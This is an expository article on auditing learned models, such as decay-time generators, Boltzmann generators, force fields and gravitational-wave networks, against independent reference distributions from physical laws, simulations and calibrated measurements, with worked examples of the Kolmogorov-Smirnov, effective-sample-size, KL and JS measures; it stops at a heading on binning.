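# Checking learned models against external reference distributions from physics and measurement

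## What it means to check a model against an external reference

A learned model is a computer system that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some learned models forecast the weather, some write text, and some generate imitation data for physicists when simulating every particle collision in full would take too much computing. Running such a model many times on the same inputs produces a range of outputs, and how often each occurs is the model's output distribution. An audit against an external reference compares this distribution with one obtained independently of the model and its training data. The reference can come from a physical law, a first-principles simulation or a set of careful measurements. The practice has no settled name or founding text, but particle physicists, molecular simulators, weather forecasters and measurement specialists each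 have a version of it.

A conventional physics simulation starts from equations, and when it goes wrong its developers can often trace the fault to a particular approximation. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026), a review for physicists, contrasts this with generative networks, which approximate a distribution from a finite sample and have no explicit access to the laws that produced it. Such a network needs an outside check because nothing inside it shows what it has missed.

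### Held-out data

Developers usually check a learned model against data from its own dataset. They set some of the data aside, fit the model on the rest, and then measure its performance on the part they set aside. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, describes the common three-way split: the developer uses training data to fit the model's parameters, validation data to make choices such as when to stop training, and test data only after fixing everything else. Testing on held-out data exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples, because such a model does badly on new ones. The result is noisy when data are scarce, and a larger dataset reduces the noise. In the guide's example of 18 held-out cases, one random split yields 17 correct predictions and another yields 14.

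Collecting more data from a source does not correct an error that runs through all of it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument whose scores support a conclusion only under stated validity conditions. A good held-out score supports the conclusion that the model will do about as well on further cases from the same source, but not that the source describes the world correctly. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of text classifiers, draws its training and test items from one generator, with the same nine categories and answer options. It describes every accuracy it reports as accuracy "on new items from the training generator", and gives this as the main limit on how far the results transfer.

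Medical researchers often test a model on a second dataset as well. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025), which uses data from two large stroke trials, distinguishes internal validation, which randomly splits the patients within one dataset, from external validation, which applies the model to a new dataset. External validation is the harder test and can expose faults peculiar to the original dataset, but it can miss errors that both datasets share. For example, if two hospitals use the same make of faulty instrument, their records will agree with each other but be wrong about the patients.

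### A model trained on a slow clock

Radioactive decay is simple enough to work through in full. An unstable nucleus has the same chance of decaying in the next second however long it has already survived. Decay times therefore follow an exponential distribution, and the probability that a nucleus survives beyond a time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ (tau) is the mean lifetime. For example, an isotope might have a mean lifetime of 100 seconds, which several laboratories have established using their own good clocks.

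Another laboratory records a large number of decays with a clock that runs 10% slow, counting 90 seconds for every 100 that pass. Multiplying all the values of an exponential distribution by the same factor gives another exponential distribution, so the records look ordinary, with a mean of 90 seconds. A developer trains a model on most of the records and holds back the rest. If the training goes well, the model generates exponential decay times with a mean of 90 seconds. The model then passes a check against the held-out records, which have the same mean, but fails a check against the exponential law with its mean of 100 seconds.

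No refinement of the held-out test would have revealed that the clock was slow. Another laboratory with a perfect clock and a different isotope, whose nuclei live for 90 seconds on average, would produce records with the same distribution as those from the slow clock. Any calculation that uses only the records must therefore give the same answer in both laboratories, apart from chance. If P is the distribution in nature, Q the distribution of the records and M the model's output distribution, then the held-out test compares M with Q, and the external audit compares M with P. When Q differs from P, the model with the best held-out score is the one that reproduces the error most closely.

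Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, produced this effect on purpose. They added errors to the labels of a training set and measured accuracy as the share of errors grew. When the same errors also went into the validation set, models appeared to perform well even with 25% of the labels wrong. The mechanism does not depend on the 25% figure, which is better read as an illustration than as a general threshold, since the paper does not name its dataset and Klawa works for a data-labelling company.

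Video generation provides a case much closer to the slow clock. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave six video generators of that year an opening image of a ball at a known height, between half a metre and four metres, and had each one generate the fall. From the height h and the time to impact t, they computed an effective gravitational acceleration, 2h/t². The averages for the six generators lay between 1.51 and 2.27 metres per second squared, roughly the gravity of the Moon, compared with 9.81 on Earth. Their hypotheses for the cause include slow-motion footage in the training data and training objectives that reward visual quality and ignore dynamics. If slow-motion footage is a cause, clips held out from the same collection would contain it too, and a comparison with those clips would understate the fault.

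Slow playback explained only part of the result. For each generator, Thozhiyoor and colleagues estimated a single speed-up factor from 30 of the drops and applied it to the other 45. The averages rose to between 9.39 and 13.85, but the individual drops stayed scattered, ranging from 1.26 to 29.11 for Google's Veo 3. If a constant error in playback speed were the only problem, the correction would have removed that scatter. The researchers then had the generators drop two balls from different heights in the same frame. The ratio of the squared fall times should equal the ratio of the heights, whatever the strength of gravity, the scale of the picture or the playback speed. Most of the generators failed that test as well.

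### The audit in five steps

An audit of this kind comes down to five steps, and the decay model supplies figures for each.

1. Fix the reference. The auditor writes down the distribution and its origin: exponential, with a mean of 100 seconds, from lifetime measurements that did not use the slow clock.
2. Choose the observable, which is the quantity to compute from each output. For the decay model it is the decay time itself, in seconds.
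3. Draw samples. The auditor runs the model 10,000 times under stated settings.
4. Compute a distance between the samples and the reference. One simple choice, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the widest gap at any time between the fraction of nuclei that have decayed in the samples and the fraction under the law. The gap is widest at about 95 seconds, when 38.7% of nuclei should survive and only about 34.9% of the model's do. The distance is close to 0.039.
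5. Apply a decision rule stated in advance. Suppose the rule was to fail any model with a distance above 0.016, a value that a perfect model would exceed in about one audit out of a hundred. The decay model fails.

The auditor's choices at each step can change the result. With 100 draws instead of 10,000, the threshold for the same false-alarm rate rises to about 0.16, and the faulty model would usually pass. The choice of observable determines which errors the check can detect. In every exponential distribution the median is about 0.69 of the mean, so an auditor who looked only at that ratio would find nothing wrong with the decay model. The two-ball test is also insensitive to time scale, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues chose it for that reason, because a generated video has no reliable clock. An auditor who sees the distance before choosing the threshold can set it to make the model pass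 or fail.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits the decay model because the decay law gives the reference distribution as a formula. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that in most practical settings the auditor has only samples from the model and the reference, and so needs a two-sample test. Other measures, such as the Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences, account for the whole distribution rather than only the largest gap between the cumulative distributions.

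Even in physics, much validation doesn't use an external reference. Diefenbacher and colleagues take their reference samples from a held-out test set, and when they discuss uncertainties, they assume that the training data describe nature perfectly or that someone can calibrate them separately. The slow clock violates the first assumption. Their review also recommends checks from outside the data, such as testing whether generated collisions conserve energy and momentum. These checks can catch a model that matches its data on average but breaks a physical law.

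### Where the practice comes from

Most of this procedure is more than a century old. Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, introduced the chi-square test of goodness of fit, which Stigler (2008), in *Karl Pearson's Theoretical Errors and the Advances They Inspired*, places among his most famous achievements. One of Pearson's examples used dice. The biologist W. F. R. Weldon had thrown twelve dice 26,306 times and counted how many showed a five or a six on each throw. Probability theory gives the expected counts for fair dice without using the throws. Pearson took the difference between observed and expected counts in each of 13 groups, squared it, divided it by the expected count and added up the results. The total was 43.87, and he put the odds against so large a deviation by chance at 62,499 to 1. According to Huang, in *Testing Goodness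 of Fit Using Chi-Square*, Pearson attributed the deviation to the hollowed-out pips on cheap dice, which make the six face lighter than the one face opposite. Pearson's paper also separates theories known beforehand, like the one for fair dice, from the more common case in which the statistician has to infer the theoretical curve from the sample. Pearson noted that a curve fitted to a sample should lie closer to that sample than the true curve does, so a model's agreement with the data it was fitted to is weak evidence that the model is correct.

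Metrology, the science of measurement, contributed the requirement that a reference have a documented origin. Its international organisation dates back to the Metre Convention of 1875, signed "for all times, for all peoples" (EURAMET, 2025). Engineers contributed the practice of validating computer simulations. Before they rely on a simulated wing or bridge, they compare its predictions with measurements on a real structure. Metrologists also use the term validation, but with an emphasis on intended use. Under the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (OIML, 2012), a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water must be validated separately before a laboratory relies on it for human serum.

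### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Metrologists and forecasters use the word "calibrated" differently. In the *Vocabulary*, calibrating an instrument means establishing how its readings relate to the values of a standard, including the uncertainties in both, and then using that relation to turn readings into results. This is different from adjusting the instrument. Suppose a technician compares the slow clock with a standard, finds that it counts 90 seconds for every 100, and divides each later reading by 0.9. The technician has calibrated the clock, although it runs as slowly as before. Likewise, a calibrated reference has values tied to a standard, with a stated uncertainty.

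A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model assigns a probability of 68% to each of many intervals, about 68% of them should contain the true value. The decay model is calibrated against records from an uncalibrated instrument. It gives a 50% probability that a nucleus will decay within 62.4 seconds, and half of the nuclei in the held-out records do. When timed with an accurate clock, only 46% decay within 62.4 seconds.

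### How the reference itself can fail

Calibration is a reason to trust a reference, but it does not guarantee that the reference is correct. Metrologists call a result traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a standard. Uncertainty grows along the chain, and according to the vocabulary that OIML publishes, traceability does not ensure "an absence of mistakes". A reference is miscalibrated if it is biased or noisier than its stated uncertainty allows. If the accepted lifetime of 100 seconds were wrong and the nuclei's true lifetime were 90 seconds, an accurate model would fail the audit.

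A reference can also lose its independence from the model it is meant to check. We can call this "baseline capture", though the term is not established. Suppose the compilers of a nuclear data table start including the decay model's output in the measurements they average. The published lifetime drifts from 100 seconds towards 90, and the model moves closer to the reference, although neither the model nor the nuclei have changed.

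## What can serve as a reference: laws, simulations and measurements

The decay law is an unusually convenient reference because it gives the probability of every outcome from a measured mean lifetime. More often, a law gives only part of a distribution, and the auditor has to get the rest from simulations or measurements. The source of a reference determines how uncertain it is and which faults in a model it can expose.

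### Exact constraints

The total energy of an isolated group of atoms never changes, so an auditor can test a learned model of atomic motion against that rule without collecting reference data. Molecular dynamics, the standard method for simulating such motion, computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by a tiny time step, and repeats. Neural networks now often replace the slow quantum-mechanical calculation of the forces. Some of these networks predict an energy and derive the forces from its slope, which guarantees that the forces conserve energy. Others predict the forces directly, which takes less computing but removes the guarantee.

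In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) trained both types of network on the same data for liquid water. The direct network was faster, and its average force error on test data was only about 30% larger. They then simulated water with no heat flowing in or out. With the direct network, the water heated up by about 7 degrees every picosecond (a trillionth of a second). With ORB, a general-purpose network that also predicts forces directly, it heated up about ten times faster.

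A thermostat, a routine that adjusts the simulated atoms' speeds to hold a set temperature, can hide this fault. When Bigi and colleagues added one that rescales all the speeds together, the direct network's average temperature came within 0.3 degrees of the 300 kelvin target. But the oxygen atoms were about 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms about 4 degrees too cold. In classical physics, atoms of every element have the same temperature at equilibrium, a rule known as equipartition. Bigi, Spies and Ceriotti (2025), in *Learning the action for long-time-step simulations of molecular dynamics*, also found energy drift and unequal temperatures in networks that predict where atoms will be after a long time step. They recommend both as indirect diagnostics.

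Physics sometimes fixes a whole distribution. At constant temperature, the kinetic energies of the atoms in almost any substance follow a known formula, the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution. *Simple quantitative tests to validate sampling from thermodynamic ensembles* (2012) points out that standard statistical methods can test a simulation against this formula, but that potential energy had no comparable standard test. Passing the kinetic test reveals little about whether a model puts the atoms in the right places. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) explains that, with one common thermostat, the velocities at equilibrium are independent of the positions.

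Quantum mechanics also gives exact values, such as the energy levels of a hydrogen atom, which lie at −13.6/n² electronvolts for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, apart from small corrections. A model that generates hydrogen spectra should therefore produce a red line at a wavelength of 656 nanometres, emitted when atoms drop from the third level to the second. The energy levels determine the wavelengths of the lines, but their brightness also depends on the state of the gas.

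Constraints like these carry almost no uncertainty beyond rounding and the size of the time step. But a model can satisfy them and still be wrong about everything else. For example, a model that produced the same motionless molecule every time would conserve energy perfectly.

### The ranks of a calibrated forecast

Forecasts of any continuous quantity can be checked against an exact mathematical reference. If the forecasts are calibrated in the forecasters' sense, 10% of outcomes fall below their forecasts' 10% points, 20% below their 20% points, and so on. To check this, the auditor computes F(x) for each outcome x, where F(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to a value of x or less. Statisticians call this step the probability integral transform. If the forecasts are calibrated, the values of F(x) over many forecasts should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

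For the decay model trained on the slow clock, F(t) is 1 − e^(−t/90). If a laboratory times new decays with an accurate clock, 12.6% of them will fall above the model's 90% point and 9.0% below its 10% point, when both figures should be 10%. Mathematically, the values of F(t) spread evenly if the model is correct, but the check is only as independent as the observations it uses. The check would miss the fault here too if it used records from the slow clock.

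Weather forecasters seldom have a formula for F. They run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions, which gives them a set of possible outcomes called an ensemble. With an ensemble of nine, they can make a rank histogram in three steps:

1. Sort the nine forecast temperatures for a particular day and place.
2. When the observation arrives, count how many of the nine lie below it. This count, from 0 to 9, is the observation's rank.
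3. Repeat for many days and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the ensemble is calibrated, the observation is like a tenth draw from the same distribution, and all ten ranks are equally likely. Over 1,000 independent days, each rank should occur about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Too many observations at ranks 0 and 9 usually mean that the forecasts lie too close together, while a hump in the middle means that they are too spread out. A slope from one end to the other shows that the forecasts are consistently too warm or too cold.

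However, a forecast can have a flat histogram and still not be useful. Someone who issued the long-run distribution of July temperatures every day in July would get a flat histogram without knowing anything about the next day's weather.

### A target density known up to a constant

For a molecule at thermal equilibrium, physics gives the relative probability of every arrangement of its atoms. Under the Boltzmann distribution, an arrangement x with potential energy U(x) has a probability density proportional to e^(−U(x)/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is an integral over all arrangements, which is infeasible to compute for most molecules of interest. An auditor can therefore work out that one arrangement is 20 times as probable as another, but not how probable either is.

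Molecular dynamics can produce samples from this distribution, but slowly. According to Olsson, Noé and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Under the Streetlight*, each step covers about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, while a molecule may take between a microsecond and a second to cross from one stable shape to another. In 2019 Frank Noé and others introduced Boltzmann generators, learned models that produce independent arrangements directly. A generator also gives the exact probability density q(x) with which it produces each arrangement x. The user divides the target density by q(x) to get an importance weight, w = e^(−U(x)/kT)/q(x). An above-average weight means that the model generates the arrangement too rarely, and weighting the samples corrects for this when the user computes averages. *Coarse-Grained Boltzmann Generators* (2026) contrasts these models with Boltzmann emulators, which use similar networks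 but leave out the weights, so their errors go uncorrected.

Suppose a generator produces five arrangements with weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The last one has 60% of the total weight, so the five samples carry less information than five equally weighted ones would. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this loss. Here it is 10²/40 = 2.5, so the five samples are equivalent to 2.5 equally weighted ones. Five equal weights would give 5, and one weight much larger than all the others would give a value close to 1. Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the result, so the unknown constant does not matter.

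The score also measures how far the model is from the target. Divided by the number of samples, it equals 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the weights after scaling them to an average of 1. In the example, v is 1, so the score is half the number of samples. If the model matched the target exactly, v would be zero.

However, the effective sample size can be high even when the model misses a large part of the distribution. For example, a molecule may have two equally probable shapes, A and B, which correspond to energy wells of the same depth and width. Suppose a model reproduces the arrangements within A perfectly but never generates B. Its density within A is exactly twice the true density, because it puts all its probability where only half belongs. Every sample therefore gets the same weight, and the effective sample size is 100%.

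If the model instead generates B once in a thousand draws, about ten of 10,000 samples would have shape B, each with a weight about a thousand times larger than the others. The effective sample size would be about 40, or 0.4%. With only 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that none would have shape B, in which case the auditor would again see a perfect score. *Boltzmann generators for amorphous particle systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated particles. As the number of samples grew, a few with very large weights came to dominate the averages and the score fell. It levelled off only once enough samples had come from the important region.

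Specialists disagree about how much to rely on effective sample size. *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (Rehman, Tan and colleagues, 2026) excludes it from the main metrics because models that collapse into a single energy minimum score well on it. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still want it reported for every Boltzmann generator, because it requires no reference simulation. They cite a model that did well on held-out data and on a standard plot of molecular angles but misrepresented a rare state. Its effective sample size was only about 3%. *Prefix-Conditioned Boltzmann Generators* (Rindtorff and Tong, 2026) describes the score as necessary but not sufficient, although Tong also co-wrote the paper that excluded it. For an audit, the case for keeping it is stronger, because a low score is good evidence of a mismatch, though a high score means little until the auditor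 has confirmed that the model generates all the known states.

Rindtorff and Tong tested a network with 640 million parameters on peptides (short chains of amino acids) that were not in its training data. They drew 10,000 samples for each peptide. The average effective sample size was 65.7% of the samples for chains of two amino acids, 39.9% for chains of four and 7.8% for chains of eight. They also ran ROBIN, an earlier network from Rehman and colleagues, on the same peptides, and its averages were 3.6%, 3.1% and 1.5%.

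These figures follow a common practice of clipping the largest 0.2% of the weights, which keeps a few extreme samples from dominating the results. Clipping can also hide the fault an auditor is looking for. In the two-shape example, the ten samples of B are only 0.1% of the total, so clipping would bring the score back to almost 100%.

The weights compare a model with an energy function, which only approximates nature, so even a perfect effective sample size would not reveal errors in that approximation. Rindtorff and Tong also used a network to estimate the free energy of dissolving small molecules in water. For the molecules that met their quality thresholds, the estimates differed from experiment by an average of 4.2 or 4.9 kilocalories per mole, depending on the method. Conventional simulations differed from experiment by 2.5, so part of the error probably comes from the energy function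 and the simplified treatment of water.

### The same weights in gravitational-wave astronomy

Astronomers use importance weights to check networks that analyze gravitational waves. When two black holes merge, detectors record a faint signal. Astronomers use this signal to infer about fifteen quantities, including the black holes' masses, spins and distance. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of values given the data is proportional to the probability of those values before the observation multiplied by the probability of the data given those values. As with molecules, the constant of proportionality is hard to compute. Conventional sampling takes hours to days for a typical event.

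In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) used a network called DINGO to propose values and then computed weights for its proposals. Over 42 mergers, the median effective sample size was 10.9% of the samples with one theoretical model of the waves and 4.4% with another. Many of the events with the lowest percentages had known problems, such as bursts of noise in a detector. When they ran the network on a recording that contained a noise burst and no signal, the effective sample size was about 0.001%, or one effective sample in 100,000.

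More recent networks score in the same range. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (Kofler, Dax and colleagues, 2025) reports a median sample efficiency of 4.2% over 48 events, compared with 1.4% for a less flexible network on 30 of them. In *BilbyFlow*, Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026) report a median of 7% over 38 events, with 29 above 1%. They regard 1% as good because they aim to correct the network's output, and generating extra samples takes little compute. At 7%, they need about 14 samples for each effective one. An auditor checking whether the network's uncorrected output matched the target would read 7% as a clear mismatch.

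The target can also contain mistakes. According to Kofler and colleagues, an earlier DINGO study handled one factor in the likelihood incorrectly, which probably lowered its scores. The weights in that study were therefore calculated against a slightly wrong target.

Ranks can expose some of the faults that weights miss. Astronomers simulate signals from sources whose properties they choose, and record where each true value falls in the distribution that the network infers. If the network never proposed one of two possible sky positions, for example, many true values would fall outside its range and receive the lowest or highest ranks. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) applies this check to two networks, after weighting, with 500 simulated signals for each. All of these signals had an effective sample size above 100,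 so the check does not cover signals on which the networks did very badly.

### Simulations from first principles

When no formula gives the density, a simulation can supply samples. Particle physicists have a well-established chain of programs for this, described by Diefenbacher and colleagues. The first program generates the initial collision. Others follow the fragments as they radiate energy and form new particles, and the last models how those particles pass through the detector. Cosmologists use a similar chain that starts from the nearly uniform matter of the early universe and lets gravity pull it into clusters. Researchers can use samples from such a chain to check almost any property of a learned model, including correlations among many quantities. Physicists already use them to test fast learned substitutes for detector simulation.

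A simulated reference has two main sources of uncertainty. One is the limited number of samples, and running the simulation four times as long halves this noise. The other is error from approximations in the theory and in the description of the detector, which longer runs do not reduce. If developers trained a model on a simulator's output, fresh output from that simulator is only another held-out test. The simulator is an external reference only for a model that learned from something else, such as measurements.

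In molecular dynamics, the length of the simulation matters as much as its accuracy. If a protein takes a millisecond to change shape, a simulation of 100 nanoseconds will almost always contain only one shape. Olsson and colleagues list four widely shared datasets with roughly 10 to 100 nanoseconds of simulation per molecule, which is long enough to check small vibrations but not slow changes of shape. Using a reference that is too short can even make a better model score worse. In one case they describe, a model trained on short simulations generated states that appeared in neither the training data nor the test data. Much longer simulations confirmed that these states were real, although researchers would normally have dismissed them as errors by the model.

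Olsson and colleagues conclude that a reference is suitable only if it could in principle contain the rare events that a model's developers claim it captures. They want anyone who publishes a simulated reference to state the energy function, the sampling method, the evidence that the simulation ran long enough, and the total computing time. They also warn against comparing simulations with different energy functions or temperatures, because the comparison then mixes those differences with the model's errors. Rindtorff and Tong had this problem with molecules in water, where the effective sample sizes collapsed because the energy function used for the weights differed from the one behind the training data.

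### Measurements and test objects

A measurement can expose errors that a model and a simulation share. To serve as a reference, it needs to be traceable to a standard. For the lifetime of an isotope, the standard is the second, which scientists define as 9,192,631,770 cycles of a particular radiation from caesium atoms. National laboratories keep clocks based on this definition and broadcast time signals. A physics laboratory that calibrates its clock against such a signal can trace its time measurements back to the definition in a few steps. The laboratory with the slow clock had skipped this calibration, which would have exposed a 10% error at once.

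An uncertainty budget lists everything that could have shifted a result and estimates the size of each effect. Suppose a laboratory reports a mean lifetime of 100 seconds from 40,000 decays. The limited number of decays contributes an uncertainty of 0.5 seconds, the calibration of the clock 0.3 seconds and the correction for background radiation 0.4 seconds. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.4²), or about 0.7 seconds. Metrologists often double this figure to get a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, here 98.6 to 101.4 seconds.

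The budget limits what an audit can establish. A model with a mean of 90 seconds is clearly wrong, but one with a mean of 99 seconds is compatible with the measurement, however many samples the auditor draws from it. Measuring a hundred times as many decays would shrink the first contribution from 0.5 to 0.05 seconds, but the combined uncertainty would fall only to 0.5 seconds because the clock and the background would still contribute just as much.

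The same approach applies in medical imaging, where a learned model's output is much more complicated. A CT scanner measures how strongly X-rays weaken along many lines through the body, and software reconstructs an image from these measurements. Learned reconstruction can produce a clear image from a lower dose, but it relies partly on patterns in its training images. A sharp image may therefore show details that aren't in the patient or omit real ones. Nobody knows the exact composition of a living patient, so technicians also scan test objects called phantoms. A simple phantom is a plastic cylinder with inserts of known materials. Its manufacturer can weigh the ingredients and measure the dimensions with calibrated instruments. CT images also have a fixed scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000.

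Suppose one insert should read 100 on this scale, with an uncertainty of 2. A technician scans it 50 times, and the values from the learned reconstruction average 91, with a standard deviation of 10. The uncertainty of the average is 10/√50, or about 1.4. Combining this with the phantom's uncertainty of 2 gives about 2.4. The average is 9 too low, almost four times the combined uncertainty, so the reconstruction is probably biased for that material. More scans would reduce the uncertainty of the average but not the uncertainty of the phantom.

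A phantom's main limitation is that it is much simpler than a person. A network trained on human anatomy might do badly on a plain cylinder and well on patients, or the other way round. More realistic phantoms narrow this gap, but their exact contents are harder to establish.

### Reanalyses and other hybrids

Measurements are often too sparse to serve as a reference on their own. For example, weather stations and balloons leave large parts of the oceans uncovered. A reanalysis fills these gaps by combining past observations with a physics-based forecast model. At each step, the model produces a short forecast, and the reanalysis adjusts it towards the observations.

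In the simplest version, each source counts in proportion to one over its squared uncertainty. If the forecast is 14 degrees with an uncertainty of 2, and a nearby thermometer reads 16 degrees with an uncertainty of 1, the combined value is 15.6 degrees. Where there are no observations nearby, the result stays close to the forecast. A reanalysis gives the auditor a complete map at regular times, but its uncertainty varies from place to place and it can contain errors from the forecast model. An auditor who compares a learned weather model with a reanalysis is partly comparing it with another model, and the comparison is even less independent if the learned model was trained on that reanalysis.

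The targets in gravitational-wave astronomy are hybrids too. They combine a real recording with a theory of the waves and assumptions about the noise, so a disagreement between the network and the target can come from any of these as well as from the network.

### Matching the observable to the reference

A good model can fail an audit against a good reference if the two describe different quantities. An easy mistake is to compare single draws with averages. In the decay example, individual decay times have a mean and standard deviation of 100 seconds. Averages over 100 decays have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 10 seconds. An auditor who compared a perfect model's individual outputs with a table of these averages would conclude that the model's standard deviation was ten times too large.

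In weather forecasting, the reverse mistake is to treat the mean of the possible outcomes as a sample of real weather. A network trained to minimise average squared error tends to predict this mean. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the mean shows moderate rain on both sides, which may be unlike anything that could happen on a single day. It is still reasonable to compare such a forecast with the average of many possible outcomes.

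Laboratory measurements of molecules are often averages over very many copies, so the auditor has to convert a model's samples into the same form. Olsson and colleagues call this conversion a forward model, and ask researchers to report it along with the measurement procedure and the uncertainty. For protein folding, the auditor finds the fraction p of generated structures that are folded and computes −kT ln(p/(1 − p)), the folding free energy that laboratories measure. At room temperature, a protein that is folded 99% of the time has a folding free energy of about −2.7 kilocalories per mole.

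Even a correctly matched average can change very little when a model has the fault being checked for. Olsson and colleagues took a long simulation of a protein fragment that switches between three states, and computed how far each atom typically moves from its average position. The results were nearly the same within each state as in the whole simulation, so a model that generated only one of the three states could pass a check based on this quantity. Comparing the fraction of time spent in each state would reveal the error. Checking how fast a model switches between states requires a measurement that depends on time, because two models can spend the same fraction of time in each state and switch at very different rates.

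The best observable is usually close to the model's intended use. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, ran simulations with several learned force models and found that those with the smallest force errors did not always produce the best simulations. One of their observables was the radial distribution function, which gives the density of atoms at each distance from a given atom. It is an average in both simulation and experiment, so an auditor can compare a model's curve with one from a first-principles simulation and with one measured in water.

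## Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Once an auditor has matched the observable to the reference, they have two distributions of the same quantity to compare. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, takes every possible outcome into account, unlike the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric variant that is never infinite.

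### An average log-likelihood ratio

For any output, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that output is under the model than under the reference. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the model's outputs. If the model produces value i with probability Mᵢ and the reference gives it probability Pᵢ, then

KL(M‖P) = Σ Mᵢ ln(Mᵢ/Pᵢ).

For a continuous quantity, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum: KL(M‖P) = ∫ m(x) ln(m(x)/p(x)) dx. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The integrand can be negative at some values of x, but the integral is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Changing the units of x from seconds to minutes multiplies both densities by 60, so their ratio and the divergence stay the same.

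Suppose another laboratory's clock runs 10% fast, and a model trained on its records generates decay times with a mean of 110 seconds instead of 100. For a decay time t in units of 100 seconds, the log-likelihood ratio of the model to the reference is 0.0909t − 0.0953. Decay times above about 105 seconds are evidence for the model, and shorter ones are evidence for the reference. The model's mean decay time is 1.1 in these units, so the average log ratio over its samples is 0.1000 − 0.0953, or about 0.0047 nats.

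The log ratios of independent samples add up, so the KL divergence gives the rate at which evidence accumulates. After 1,000 samples from the model, the expected total is 4.7 nats, or odds of about 110 to 1 that the samples came from the model and not the reference. After 100 samples, the expected total is 0.47 nats, and the scatter is so large that about a third of the time the samples would fit the reference better than the model that produced them.

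### Which distribution comes first

The auditor can also average the log ratio over the reference's outcomes, which gives KL(P‖M) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ). For the fast clock, this is about 0.0044 nats. For the model trained on the slow clock, with a mean of 90 seconds, KL(M‖P) is 0.0054 nats and KL(P‖M) is 0.0058. The order makes little difference when the distributions are this close, but it matters a great deal when one includes outcomes that the other lacks.

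With the model first, the divergence is infinite if the model ever produces a type of output that is impossible under the reference. With the reference first, it is infinite if there is a type of output that is possible under the reference but that the model never produces. Each order is also insensitive to the other fault. For example, a molecule might spend 1% of its time in a rare shape that a model never generates. If the model is otherwise correct, the divergence with the model first is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, while the divergence with the reference first is infinite. If the model instead puts 1% of its outputs into a physically impossible shape, the two values are swapped.

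An auditor looking for impossible outputs should therefore put the model first, and one looking for missing states should put the reference first. In practice, the choice often depends on which probabilities are available. Putting the model first requires the reference's probability for each of the model's outputs, which a physical law may supply. Putting the reference first requires the model's probability for each reference outcome, which many generators can't provide. A Boltzmann generator provides its own density, but its target has an unknown constant that shifts the model-first divergence by a fixed amount. An auditor can therefore rank two generators for the same molecule without knowing how large either divergence is.

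### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

The JS divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with an equal mixture of the two. If the mixture is A = (M + P)/2, then

JS(M, P) = ½ KL(M‖A) + ½ KL(P‖A).

Suppose a reference gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The KL divergence with the model first is infinite, because the model gives positive probability to the third outcome, which the reference forbids. With the reference first, it is ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.223 nats. The JS divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their equal mixture, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). These are 0.105 nats for the reference and 0.044 nats for the model, so the JS divergence is about 0.075 nats.

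The JS divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Each distribution makes up half of the mixture, so no outcome can be more than twice as probable under either one as under the mixture. The divergence equals ln 2 only when the model and the reference have no outcomes in common. If a fair coin toss decides whether to draw one sample from the model or from the reference, the JS divergence is the average amount of information the sample gives about which one it came from.

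This ceiling makes the measure less sensitive to some faults. For the model that omits a shape with 1% probability, the JS divergence is only about 0.0035 nats, while the KL divergence with the reference first is infinite. The JS divergence also stops increasing once two distributions no longer overlap. If the reference has a narrow peak at 20 degrees, a model with an equally narrow peak scores ln 2 whether its peak is at 25 or 90 degrees.

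Heard and Turcotte (2013) note in *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* that the square root of the JS divergence is a metric. The direct distance between two distributions is therefore never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The divergence itself lacks this property. For example, the JS divergence between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.693, but each is only 0.216 from (0.5, 0.5), for a total of 0.432. With square roots, the direct distance is 0.833 and the two steps add up to 0.929. The property is useful when a model is compared with a simulation and the simulation with measurements. If the model is 0.1 from the simulation and the simulation is 0.2 from the measurements, all on the square-root scale and for the same observable, the model is between 0.1 and 0.3 from the measurements.

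Researchers don't always specify which version they report. *Align Your Structures* (2026), a paper on generating molecular trajectories, reports a "JSD" computed with the Python library SciPy, and the paper's formula includes the square root. A score of 0.3 on that scale corresponds to a divergence of 0.09 nats.

### Binning and its upward bias

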